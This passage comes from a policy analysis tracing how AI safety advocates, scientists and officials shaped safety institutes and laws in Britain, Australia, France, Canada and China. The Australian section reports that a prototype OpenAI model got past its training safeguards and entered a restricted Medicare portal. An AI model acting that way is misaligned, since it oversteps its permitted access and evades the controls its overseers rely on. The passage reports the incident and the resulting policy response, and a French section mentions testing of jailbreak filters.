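Sunak could found an institute with money he had already announced, without a vote in Parliament and without requiring any company to change what it sold. A law needs parliamentary time and agreement among ministers, some of whom have promised growth or investment. Companies can also threaten to withhold their products if they object to a law. Ritchie and colleagues point out that developers might leave the British market rather than follow rules that apply only there, while the EU's larger market gives it more power to make them comply.

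The companies also stood to gain from the institute, because it finds weaknesses in their systems and its staff know national security secrets that a company's testers don't. Nonprofits that asked for testing were therefore asking for something that also served the companies' interests. But the companies often opposed the nonprofits' requests for binding rules, and they had far better access to ministers.

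The community was also better equipped to help staff an institute than to get a law passed. An institute needs people who can test models, and universities and nonprofits had been training them for years. Passing a law takes votes, or at least a minister who fears losing some, and only ControlAI had seriously tried to organise political pressure, starting more than a year after the institute opened.

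The institute may even have made a law less likely. As long as companies give it access to their models voluntarily, ministers can say, as Narayan did in March, that it needs no further powers. Some experts who want regulation also hesitate to make the institute the regulator, because companies might share less with a body that could punish them. In the autumn of 2026 Lord Tarassenko proposed cyber bill amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Adopting them would bring companies closer to having a duty to provide access, but could damage the goodwill that got the institute access to Mythos.

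## Australia: a campaign for a national institute

Australia announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025, eight months after a small charity organised an open letter asking for one. The request was specific, and dated public records exist for many of the steps between the letter and the announcement. That makes Australia a good case for trying out process tracing from start to finish.

### The charity and its allies

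Greg Sadler runs the charity Good Ancestors and speaks for Australians for AI Safety, the campaign it coordinates. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) describes Good Ancestors as a "policy and research charity", though the charity's letters to ministers are typical of an advocacy group. Its grant from Open Philanthropy is about $290,000 a year, enough for a handful of staff.

The charity has close ties to effective altruism. Organisers from Australian effective altruism and AI safety groups helped with its first AI campaign in 2023. In 2025 it asked supporters abroad with a connection to Australia to sign its letter. The best-known signatory was Toby Ord, the Australian philosopher at Oxford who helped found effective altruism. Other signatories included a professor of AI at Deakin University and the director of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand.

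Some organisers were also academic supporters. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the University of Queensland, was one of two contacts for the 2023 campaign. The campaign's press release on the new institute, EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), identifies him only by his academic posts.

### From the first letter to the announcement

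In July 2023, while the government was asking the public how it should regulate AI, Australians for AI Safety published a letter to Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science. The signatories asked him to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known ones, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research. They did not ask for a national institute, and Britain did not set up its own until four months later.

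Good Ancestors also ran workshops to help people write their own submissions to the consultation, and about 50 people had attended by the time of the letter. About 75 per cent said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70 per cent said they probably wouldn't have made one without the workshop. If these shares hold for all 50 and people did as they expected, the workshops produced between 22 and 35 extra submissions. An official who only counted submissions could have mistaken these for spontaneous concern.

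In March 2024 the Senate set up an inquiry into the adoption of AI, and more than 40 experts made a joint submission to it. In May, Australia signed the Seoul Declaration at an international AI summit. Ministers and campaigners have since described the declaration as a commitment to create an institute. That September, Husic opened a consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings (Australian Government, 2024). The senators finished their inquiry in November, and their main recommendation was a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

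In January 2025 the charity Good Ancestors took its case for an institute to the Treasury. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* proposed spending 8 million to 50 million Australian dollars a year. The argument was mostly economic. Good Ancestors wrote that 69 per cent of Australians were apprehensive about AI, that distrust was slowing its adoption, and that fast adoption could be worth far more to the economy by 2030 than slow adoption. It argued that an institute would ease the distrust and help Australian firms sell AI testing to the world. It also cited the Seoul commitment and the danger of catastrophe.

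The open letter followed in March, shortly before a federal election, and called for an institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Good Ancestors added a scorecard of candidates' positions in each electorate and a tool for writing to those who hadn't replied. The organisers cited forecasts of a roughly 40 per cent chance of a hung parliament, in which small parties and independents could have bargained for both the institute and the Act. Labor won a comfortable majority instead, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic.

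On 25 November Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced that Ayres's department would house an institute to test and monitor AI models and advise on gaps in the law. They gave no budget that day, but Ayres later announced A$29.9 million. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts the budget at A$29.4 million over four years. Either figure comes to less than A$7.5 million a year, just below the bottom of the range that Good Ancestors had proposed.

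### Three explanations

An explanation has to fit the order of events, but several explanations can. Researchers who use process tracing therefore also look for evidence that only one of them would predict.

On the day of the announcement, Sadler said that it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. The dates are consistent with his claim, since Good Ancestors had asked for the money ten months earlier. But Australia had already made its commitment in Seoul before that request. Crediting the campaign with the commitment too would require evidence that officials received a request for an institute before May 2024, and the 2023 letter doesn't contain one.

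The press release lists the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Policy Design Institute and Electronic Frontiers Australia among those who had called for an institute. Their support is part of Good Ancestors' influence only if Good Ancestors persuaded them. If they reached that view on their own, ministers would have heard the request anyway.

Ministers attributed the institute to the commitment Australia made in Seoul in 2024. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025), a transcript of their press conference, Charlton said that the government was delivering on that commitment, and Ayres also cited Seoul. Neither mentioned the campaign, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect, because politicians prefer keeping a promise to giving in to pressure. The campaigners' own complaint that Australia was the only signatory still to deliver is better evidence that the Seoul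 commitment mattered. If the other signatories founded institutes without pressure from an Australian charity, Australia would probably have founded one eventually too.

The commitment made at the Seoul summit explains the delay less well. Eighteen months passed between the summit and the announcement of the institute, and the commitment alone did not produce one in that time.

The change of minister could explain the timing. Ayres had promised an AI plan by the end of 2025, and the government wanted it to attract investment and encourage businesses and households to use AI. He needed something to offer people who worried about the technology. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), Ayres and Charlton argued that the institute would make Australians confident enough to use AI. Good Ancestors had made the same argument to the Treasury in January, but we can't tell from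 the ministers' reasoning whether they got it from the campaign. The charity had drawn on an analysis by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, which ministers could have read directly.

Ayres denied breaking with his predecessor, Husic. When asked in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* about Husic's long consultation on mandatory rules, he replied that he was building on Husic's work. He then turned to the institute without saying whether the government would introduce the rules.

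The open letter asked for an institute and an AI Act. The same people signed for both, and the same scorecard promoted both, but in 2025 the government granted only the institute, so the amount of campaigning can't explain the difference. As in Britain, an institute was the easier request to grant, and this one also had an international commitment behind it. An AI Act had opponents in Washington. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), which supported the campaign, noted that a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's planned rules. The article recommended an institute as a way to act without that political risk. The campaign may still have been a cause of the institute, since campaigning may work only where there is little resistance.

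Internal records could separate the three explanations much better than public statements can.

| Record | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| A departmental plan or budget bid for an institute from 2024 | The Seoul commitment |
| A bid that failed under Husic and succeeded under Ayres for reasons to do with adoption | The change of minister |
| A private Labor promise to the scorecard's organisers, followed by the first work on a budget | The campaign |
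| Advice to Ayres that changed after a meeting with Good Ancestors | The campaign |

Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) reported that the institute fulfilled a promise Labor made before the election. This may refer to an election pledge won by the campaign, but it could just as well refer to the government's earlier commitment in Seoul.

On the public evidence, Australia would probably have founded some kind of institute without the campaign, though perhaps later. The campaigners kept pointing out that the promise was overdue, and founding the institute was an easy way for a minister already writing an AI plan to end the complaint. They had less success with the details. Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland academic, wanted a leader focused on frontier AI and credible in Silicon Valley. Saeri wanted the institute to concentrate on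 severe or catastrophic harm, but the government gave it a broader remit.

### The institute's first year

Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, heads the institute. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, says it has three tasks: to analyse and test new models, to help regulators and agencies respond to them, and to shape safe development and international rules in Australia's interests. It works with the Gradient Institute, a research body, to study what can go wrong when AI agents interact without supervision, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment.

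In May 2026 the institute agreed to share information and research with its British counterpart. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges, which would give the Australians access to a much larger team.

Conroy told the AI Safety Forum, held at the University of Sydney in July 2026, that she planned to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially harms to the most vulnerable people. Her plan was closer than Saeri's proposal to what most local specialists wanted. When Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals in late 2025, 58.2 per cent wanted the institute to cover both kinds of risk, 30.6 per cent wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks, and 11.2 per cent wanted it to focus on broader harms such as bias. The charity published this evidence against a narrow focus soon after its allies had asked for one.

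More than half of respondents also said a budget below A$10 million a year would deter them from working at the institute. People at the forum strongly supported raising the budget. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year on its institute, according to Weatherall's figures.

### The law Australia has not yet passed

The government has still not met the letter's second request. It moved away from binding rules for more than a year, and has since moved towards a different kind from those the letter requested. By early 2026 it had also dropped its own plan for an advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026). It did not respond to the 2024 Senate inquiry until April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

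On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to legislate national AI standards, which Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called a "significant policy pivot". Most of the details in the government's release, *AI in Australia's interests*, concerned data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and save water, and artists' control over their work. The release listed safety among its requirements but did not oblige developers to let outsiders test their models.

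Albanese spoke at the University of Sydney in the same week as the AI Safety Forum there, but the forum can hardly have produced the policy, which officials must have been preparing for weeks. National independence was a more visible motive. Albanese warned against handing Australia's sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies". In June, the US had allowed only its own nationals to access the most advanced models, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. The academy had supported mandatory guardrails and an AI Act in 2024, so Good Ancestors was not alone in its second request either.

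On 10 November the government announced plans to require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The law firm Piper Alderman's analysis, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), notes that there is no draft law and no threshold for which companies it would cover. The bill is due in Parliament in 2027. These duties would fall on the makers of the most capable models, whereas the 2025 letter asked for guardrails on high-risk AI more generally. A hospital or bank using an ordinary system for a risky decision could therefore be covered by the letter's proposal but not by the government's.

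### The Medicare breach

Between July and November, Australians learned that a prototype OpenAI model had broken into a government website. In June 2026, the model got past its safeguards during training and entered a restricted part of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

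Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which include considering mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that several Australian AI experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted, but that the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

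The breach also gave new importance to an existing parliamentary committee. In August, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) presented the committee in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* as an opposition initiative backed by the government. OpenAI had not yet disclosed the breach, so the committee wasn't a response to it. Submissions closed on 14 September. Signatories to a petition hosted by GetUp, a campaigning organisation, complained that people had only 16 working days to prepare them. A short deadline favours organisations that already have a written position, such as Good Ancestors.

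OpenAI's Jason Kwon had appeared before the committee by early October. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian on 7 October that the members should have asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't suggested any, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026). The complaint suggests that local experts can have a modest influence on a hearing by proposing questions, because politicians may need help deciding what to ask a technology company.

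The committee had sent Albanese a letter with its early advice on 12 October, so Walsh's appearance came too late to affect it. Piper Alderman's lawyers found that each of the six duties announced in November reflects a recommendation in that letter, and the government described its plan as aligned with the committee's advice. July's release contained none of these duties, so the committee has a much stronger claim to have shaped the plan than any single nonprofit. The breach probably made ministers more willing to act on the advice, since they released the review and the new duties on the same day. But Albanese had promised mandatory standards before he knew about the breach.

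Local groups may have influenced the committee. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, Good Ancestors' evidence to another parliamentary inquiry on cyber laws introduced in October 2024, had warned about AI-assisted hacking. Both this warning and ControlAI's shutdown proposal in Britain came well before the breach, but the warning was general and, unlike the proposal, had no distinctive wording that a historian could trace into a later law. To credit the charity with one of the six duties, a historian would need to find the duty in a submission from September and show that the members took it from there, since companies, academics and foreign laws could also have suggested it.

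A fair measure of the charity's influence would include its other requests. In April 2026 Sadler promoted a government fund, paid for by AI companies, that would compensate creators and make it easier to train models in Australia (EIN Presswire, *New polling shows a majority of Australians back copyright reform*, 2026). In July Albanese called anything less than artists' control over their work "theft" (Capital Brief, *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*). In May more than 120 people had signed a letter asking the agriculture minister to block imports of synthetic DNA from suppliers who don't screen their orders (EIN Presswire, *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap*, 2026). The minister could do that without a new law, so her response will be easier to trace than the institute's origins.

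The committee's final report, published in late November, makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) lists among them more money for the institute and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Under the government's plan, the institute would assess models and the new regulator would enforce the rules. The institute that campaigners asked for in 2025 could therefore do much of the technical work behind a law that the government had not yet promised when it founded the institute.

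## France, Canada and China: three other ways a community began

France, Canada and China each acquired a national AI safety institute, or a body that fills that role abroad, between November 2024 and February 2025, but their AI safety communities began very differently. French students built theirs almost from nothing and then looked for officials who would listen. Canada already had two of the world's most famous AI researchers, working at institutes partly funded by governments. In China, senior scientists and a former diplomat argued for AI safety from inside the system. The same four questions apply to each country: who started the community, who funded it, which leading researchers took part, and what documented effect it had on policy.

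### France: from a student association to a think tank

The French community grew out of EffiSciences, an association that promotes research with a high impact on society. Jérémy Andréoletti, one of its founders, was a doctoral student in evolutionary biology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, one of the country's most selective universities. He also helped start an effective altruism group there, and said it was difficult to grow a new organisation in his free time.

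Around 2022 EffiSciences began teaching AI safety. Its ten-day bootcamp, ML4Good, condensed parts of Redwood Research's programming bootcamp and BlueDot's reading course, both from abroad. EffiSciences counted 36 participants in the first two bootcamps and described 16 of them as highly involved afterwards.

The association's members also taught an AI safety course for credit at ENS and in a leading AI master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay, a separate university. CeSIA, which EffiSciences later founded, calls it the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI. A course that counts towards a degree can reach students who wouldn't spend ten days of their holidays at a bootcamp.

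EffiSciences reported reaching 700 students in the first year, 30 of whom were moving towards careers in AI safety research or in recruiting others to it. In 2024, CeSIA's first fundraising page gave two-year totals of more than 1,000 students and more than 30 people moving towards those careers. Either few more people moved towards them in the second year or nobody had updated the career figure.

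ML4Good has since become its own organisation and offers free tuition, meals and lodging to groups of about 20. It now has a separate track for people who want to work on policy. ML4Good says former participants have worked at places including the British institute, the European Commission and CeSIA, but doesn't say how many went to each.

EffiSciences set up the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in the spring of 2024. Most of the founding team came from EffiSciences. Florent Berthet had co-founded the French effective altruism organisation. Several of the team had ties to older groups abroad. Alexandre Variengien had interned at Redwood and written his master's thesis at Conjecture in London, and Vincent Corruble, a Sorbonne professor, regularly visited Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

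CeSIA asked for $338,000 for its first year and had already raised $150,000 of that. Salaries for the equivalent of six full-time staff came to $212,000, or about $35,000 each. By the end of 2024 it had eight employees and three freelancers. Its larger funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation. None of the main funders it named was French, although the EU's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the bootcamps.

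On the fundraising page, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked whether such a small organisation could do advocacy, research and training at once. Berthet replied that the technical work helped CeSIA make contacts in public institutions that wanted its tools. He was referring to BELLS, which tests software meant to catch dangerous requests to a chatbot. Every product CeSIA tested missed most of the attacks in at least one set. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added BELLS to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

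### The French argument over what to worry about

In March 2024, France's national AI commission, the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle, delivered its report to the government. CeSIA dates its own founding to the same month. The report's first chapter is a series of questions about AI. "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" is the twelfth, after questions about artists, the planet and a possible bubble in generative AI. The commission's members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who thinks fears of superhuman AI are badly exaggerated, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral.

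CeSIA would have put the twelfth question much nearer the top. It also disagreed with the commission about open models, which anyone can download and change. The commission wanted France to support them, partly so that a few American companies wouldn't control the technology. CeSIA worried that many more people could misuse them, and that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model after its release. Both sides have a point, but the commission's view suited a government that wanted a French AI industry.

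The dispute also shows a weakness in the French community's position. LeCun is French and shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, so an official in Paris who wanted a famous scientist's opinion could ask him. CeSIA had to look abroad for someone of similar standing. Bengio supported its newspaper article on "red lines" that AI developers should never cross, and he and Russell spoke at a symposium it helped to organise.

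### What CeSIA says it achieved

CeSIA's main claim of influence concerns the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. CeSIA took part in the drafting, and in a 2026 job advertisement it wrote that its contributions "have been incorporated" into the code. This is CeSIA's own assessment, and the advertisement doesn't identify the passages. Hundreds of other organisations and experts also commented on the drafts, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote them, so ideas he shared with CeSIA could easily have entered the code without its involvement.

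This claim would be unusually easy to check if CeSIA released its comments. The European Commission published several drafts before the final version of July 2025, so researchers could compare the comments with each draft.

CeSIA contributed to a consultation of experts before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. By its own count, the final report to the organisers cited its work 11 times. The organisers may not have found that work useful, since CeSIA later complained that the summit made no significant progress on international coordination about risks.

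CeSIA also started and coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa launched at the UN General Assembly. The signatories included 12 Nobel laureates and 11 former heads of state. This was remarkable organising for a group that had raised $150,000 about a year earlier. But the call does not bind any government, and the former heads of state who signed it can no longer commit their countries to a treaty.

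In May 2026 CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reported an OpinionWay poll in which 8 per cent of respondents wanted faster AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. CeSIA presented this as near-unanimous opposition to acceleration, but the other half of the respondents chose neither option. Asked about priorities, 62 per cent put safety, rights and ethics ahead of performance and innovation, and 21 per cent preferred the reverse.

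Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights, which is difficult to oppose. CeSIA's summary leaves out the sample size and the exact wording of the questions. The poll also doesn't show how much people care, and a voter can want slower AI development but still choose a president because of pensions or immigration.

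Meanwhile, French policy had moved in the opposite direction. President Emmanuel Macron had told the Paris summit that France would "accelerate", and his government backed the Digital Omnibus, an EU law that delays the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. CeSIA saw a better opportunity in France's 2026 G7 presidency, because the government had listed an international consensus on AI safety among its digital priorities. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA then consulted public and private funders about where research lacked funding. They described the consultation as in line with the presidency's ambitions.

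CeSIA also tried to get existing law enforced. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes an open letter of 9 July to the president of the European Commission, which can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Six other European organisations joined CeSIA in the letter, as did Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei. Benifei had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Enforcement is a better goal for a small group than new legislation, because the Commission can already impose fines and needs no new majority to do so.

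### INESIA, an institute without a new institution

France inaugurated INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. INESIA connects four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute INRIA, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. The government did not create a new legal structure, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025).

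CeSIA says it advised the government on INESIA and had close links with LNE, but there are several other explanations for the institute's creation. The government cited the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which France signed when CeSIA was at most a few months old. It also wanted a full role in the international network of institutes. *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, published by Institut Montaigne, a large and well-connected think tank, had called in 2024 for an evaluation centre, on the grounds that Britain and the US had moved quickly and France was late. France also already had the expertise, as LNE had been measuring the performance of AI systems for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025).

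France would therefore very probably have founded an institute of this kind without CeSIA. CeSIA's influence would more likely show in the institute's purpose, because CeSIA cared about catastrophic risk much more than the testing laboratories did. But as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) noted in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, France's announcement did not discuss whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The economy ministry talked about trust in AI in medicine, education, industry and information. CeSIA may have affected INESIA's later work, but its main concern did not visibly shape the launch.

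### Canada: two famous scientists and no AI law

Canada's AI research community formed for reasons other than safety. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal spent decades working on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, including years when most of their colleagues thought it a dead end. CIFAR, a research organisation that gets much of its money from Canadian governments, supported them through some of those years. In 2017 the federal government gave CIFAR 125 million Canadian dollars for a national AI strategy built around three institutes: Mila, which Bengio had founded in Montreal; the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Hinton helped to found; and Amii in Edmonton.

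The government paid for these institutes to keep talented researchers in the country and create an industry. Foreign philanthropy, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to Mila, came later and on a smaller scale. When Bengio and Hinton began to warn the public about catastrophic risks in 2023, they already had a reputation and political contacts, which CeSIA's founders would have to rely on other people for.

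In April 2024 the government announced a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of it for computing power. About 2 per cent, C$50 million over five years, was for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November. Like INESIA, it spreads its work across existing organisations. Bengio had advised the government on AI and had argued publicly for safety research, so he may well have influenced the decision. Other possible reasons are that Canada had signed the Bletchley declaration and that its closest allies already had institutes. The institute's small share of the package suggests that ministers did not accept Bengio's view of how urgent the problem was.

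The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is a better test of Bengio's influence, because it would have imposed costs on companies. The government introduced it in June 2022, before ChatGPT and before Bengio's warnings. He later urged a parliamentary committee to pass it. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended, ending all unfinished bills. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

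The bill's failure doesn't show that Bengio's advice made no difference to MPs. The bill had other problems, including complaints that it left too much to later regulations, and it died because of a crisis unrelated to AI. But the new government could have revived it and chose not to.

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a small nonprofit, also pressed Parliament to deal with the risks of the most advanced systems. Groups like this can do work that a famous scientist rarely has time for, such as going through a bill clause by clause and following up with MPs' staff. But the nonprofit's effect is hard to identify, because Bengio made much the same general case to the same people and no amendment to this bill became law.

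Bengio's two largest projects since 2023 have depended mainly on money and decisions from outside Canada. The first is the International AI Safety Report. Britain chose him to lead it after Bletchley and supplied the staff who coordinate it. The report reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, but makes no policy recommendations. It gives officials in many countries the same starting point. That may matter a good deal, but it is very hard to trace one country's law to a document that every government has.

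The second is LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, which also fund AI safety work in other countries. LawZero aims to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without having goals of its own, and could check whether other AI systems' actions were safe. Its starting funds equal about four years of the Canadian institute's budget, which is about $7 million a year.

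In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, gave Canadians a concrete reason to think about the duties of AI companies. Seven families later sued OpenAI for not alerting the police despite the attacker's months of suspicious activity on ChatGPT. The shooting was what Kingdon calls a focusing event, but it concerned a company's duty to report a dangerous user and had little to do with the loss of control that Bengio and Hinton warn about. The national AI strategy that followed in June emphasized the economic benefits of adoption, according to *Quels avantages ou risques en matière de sécurité avec l'IA?* (2026), in which the Réseau d'analyse stratégique, a network of security scholars, asked four experts about AI and security.

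### China: scientists and advisers inside the system

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Their account is the fullest available, but it ends in June 2025, and they had to rely partly on people with an interest in appearing close to the leadership.

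Four people stand out in that account. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award and has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying was a vice minister of foreign affairs and now runs a centre for international security at Tsinghua. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI.

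None of them needed to campaign to be heard, and they had raised the subject well before Western governments took it up. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of AI principles that included controllability. In 2021 a committee under Xue published ethical norms for the science ministry, including that AI should always remain under human control.

The Chinese government had different priorities. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots were mainly meant to keep AI from producing or spreading politically unwelcome material, which the party calls content security. By 2023 the leadership also wanted AI to revive an economy weakened by the Covid lockdowns, and the final version of that year's rules on generative AI was milder than the draft. People who worried about catastrophe had to present safety as compatible with development and control.

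The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders were addressing two audiences.

### What foreign contacts contributed

Chinese scientists' concern about AI arose within China, though the idea of an institute came from abroad. Several of them signed the extinction statement of May 2023. That October, Yao and others met Western colleagues in Oxford and signed a joint letter calling for coordinated action on AI safety. Further meetings in the series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced more statements. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, so its American donors paid for part of the contact between Chinese and Western scientists.

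China's government then took part in the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the US announced their AI safety institutes. China had previously preferred to discuss AI governance at the UN. The summit was a new kind of international meeting, and countries with an institute had an obvious representative to send.

In response to remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome a Chinese institute. A month later, the party's leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals. Documents of this importance take months to prepare, so the conference probably didn't lead to this goal. The wording was ambiguous because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a provincial official wrote an article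 calling for research on controlling general-purpose models.

Several groups then competed to become China's institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, as did websites claiming to represent a national institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the UN with a name close to the one CnAISDA later used. The solution was a network of rival institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. This meant the government didn't have to choose one group and exclude the others.

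Chinese companies adopted another foreign idea in a similar way. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, frontier developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would take further precautions. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and two more signed in Paris. But 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments from an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. This sequence is good evidence that the domestic commitments drew on the Seoul ones. They are voluntary, however, so they may not have changed how the companies test their models.

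### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with other countries' institutes, and it also advises the government. As of June 2025, it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, unlike the British institute. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Some of its members test models, but the association doesn't. Fu wrote that it had government support but didn't say which part of the government provided it.

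At its launch, CnAISDA proposed that governments and scientists agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This is closer to CeSIA's position than anything in the announcement of France's own institute less than two weeks earlier, even though France had an independent group campaigning on catastrophic risk and China's association had no such group behind it. The difference is probably because people worried about catastrophe helped create the Chinese association, while those in France advised officials who had other concerns. But China also risks little by using this language, because the association has no power over Chinese developers.

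Fu disagreed with her Western counterparts on some points. In an article on the launch, she defended open models against Bengio's warnings. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helped others find problems. Her position fits China's commercial interests, since many of the world's leading open models are Chinese. It is also close to the French AI commission's view.

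### Did the scientists influence Chinese policy?

Singer and colleagues call the association a significant victory for the people who had warned about catastrophic risk, but they also think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. That motive limits how much credit those people can take. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched institutes, and China was unlikely to stay out of their meetings for long. Without Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, the government would probably have sent other people, perhaps ones who cared more about industrial standards than about losing control of AI.

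The evidence that the scientists influenced policy at home is less conclusive. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the scientists may have influenced this, but Chinese leaders use similar language about floods, epidemics and financial crises. DeepSeek's success a few months earlier also gave the leaders their own reason to worry, because the next dangerous model could now come from a Chinese company.

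Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would be an early test of the association's influence. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The proposal fits the government's wish for a larger role abroad, but gives little evidence of whether the government would make Chinese developers test their models for catastrophic risks.

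In 2025 the study reported little American interest in working with CnAISDA, one of whose members was under US export restrictions. In September 2026, however, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The years of unofficial meetings may have made that easier, but there is no public evidence that the scientists involved brought it about.

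### Why China has so little independent advocacy

Chinese academics do much of what think tanks and advocacy groups do elsewhere: they advise leaders, draft principles and bring back ideas from abroad. They work within limits, because university presidents are usually party officials and research is expected to serve national goals. A professor can privately tell the leadership that it is moving too fast, but publicly organising people against its policy would be far more dangerous.

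The law also makes it difficult to found an independent group. A Chinese nonprofit normally needs an official sponsor before it can register. Since 2017 foreign nonprofits have also needed a sponsor and have had to register with the police. Elsewhere, a community usually starts with a few graduates and a grant from Open Philanthropy or Jaan Tallinn. These requirements mostly prevent that in China.

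Concordia AI, in Beijing, comes closest to the research nonprofits of other countries. It brings experts together to discuss safety and doesn't campaign against the government, so its work is more like the Safe AI Forum's than ControlAI's. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report.

This arrangement makes influence especially hard to measure because the important advice and the drafts are private. The available evidence is mostly speeches, official summaries and interviews.

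### The three countries compared

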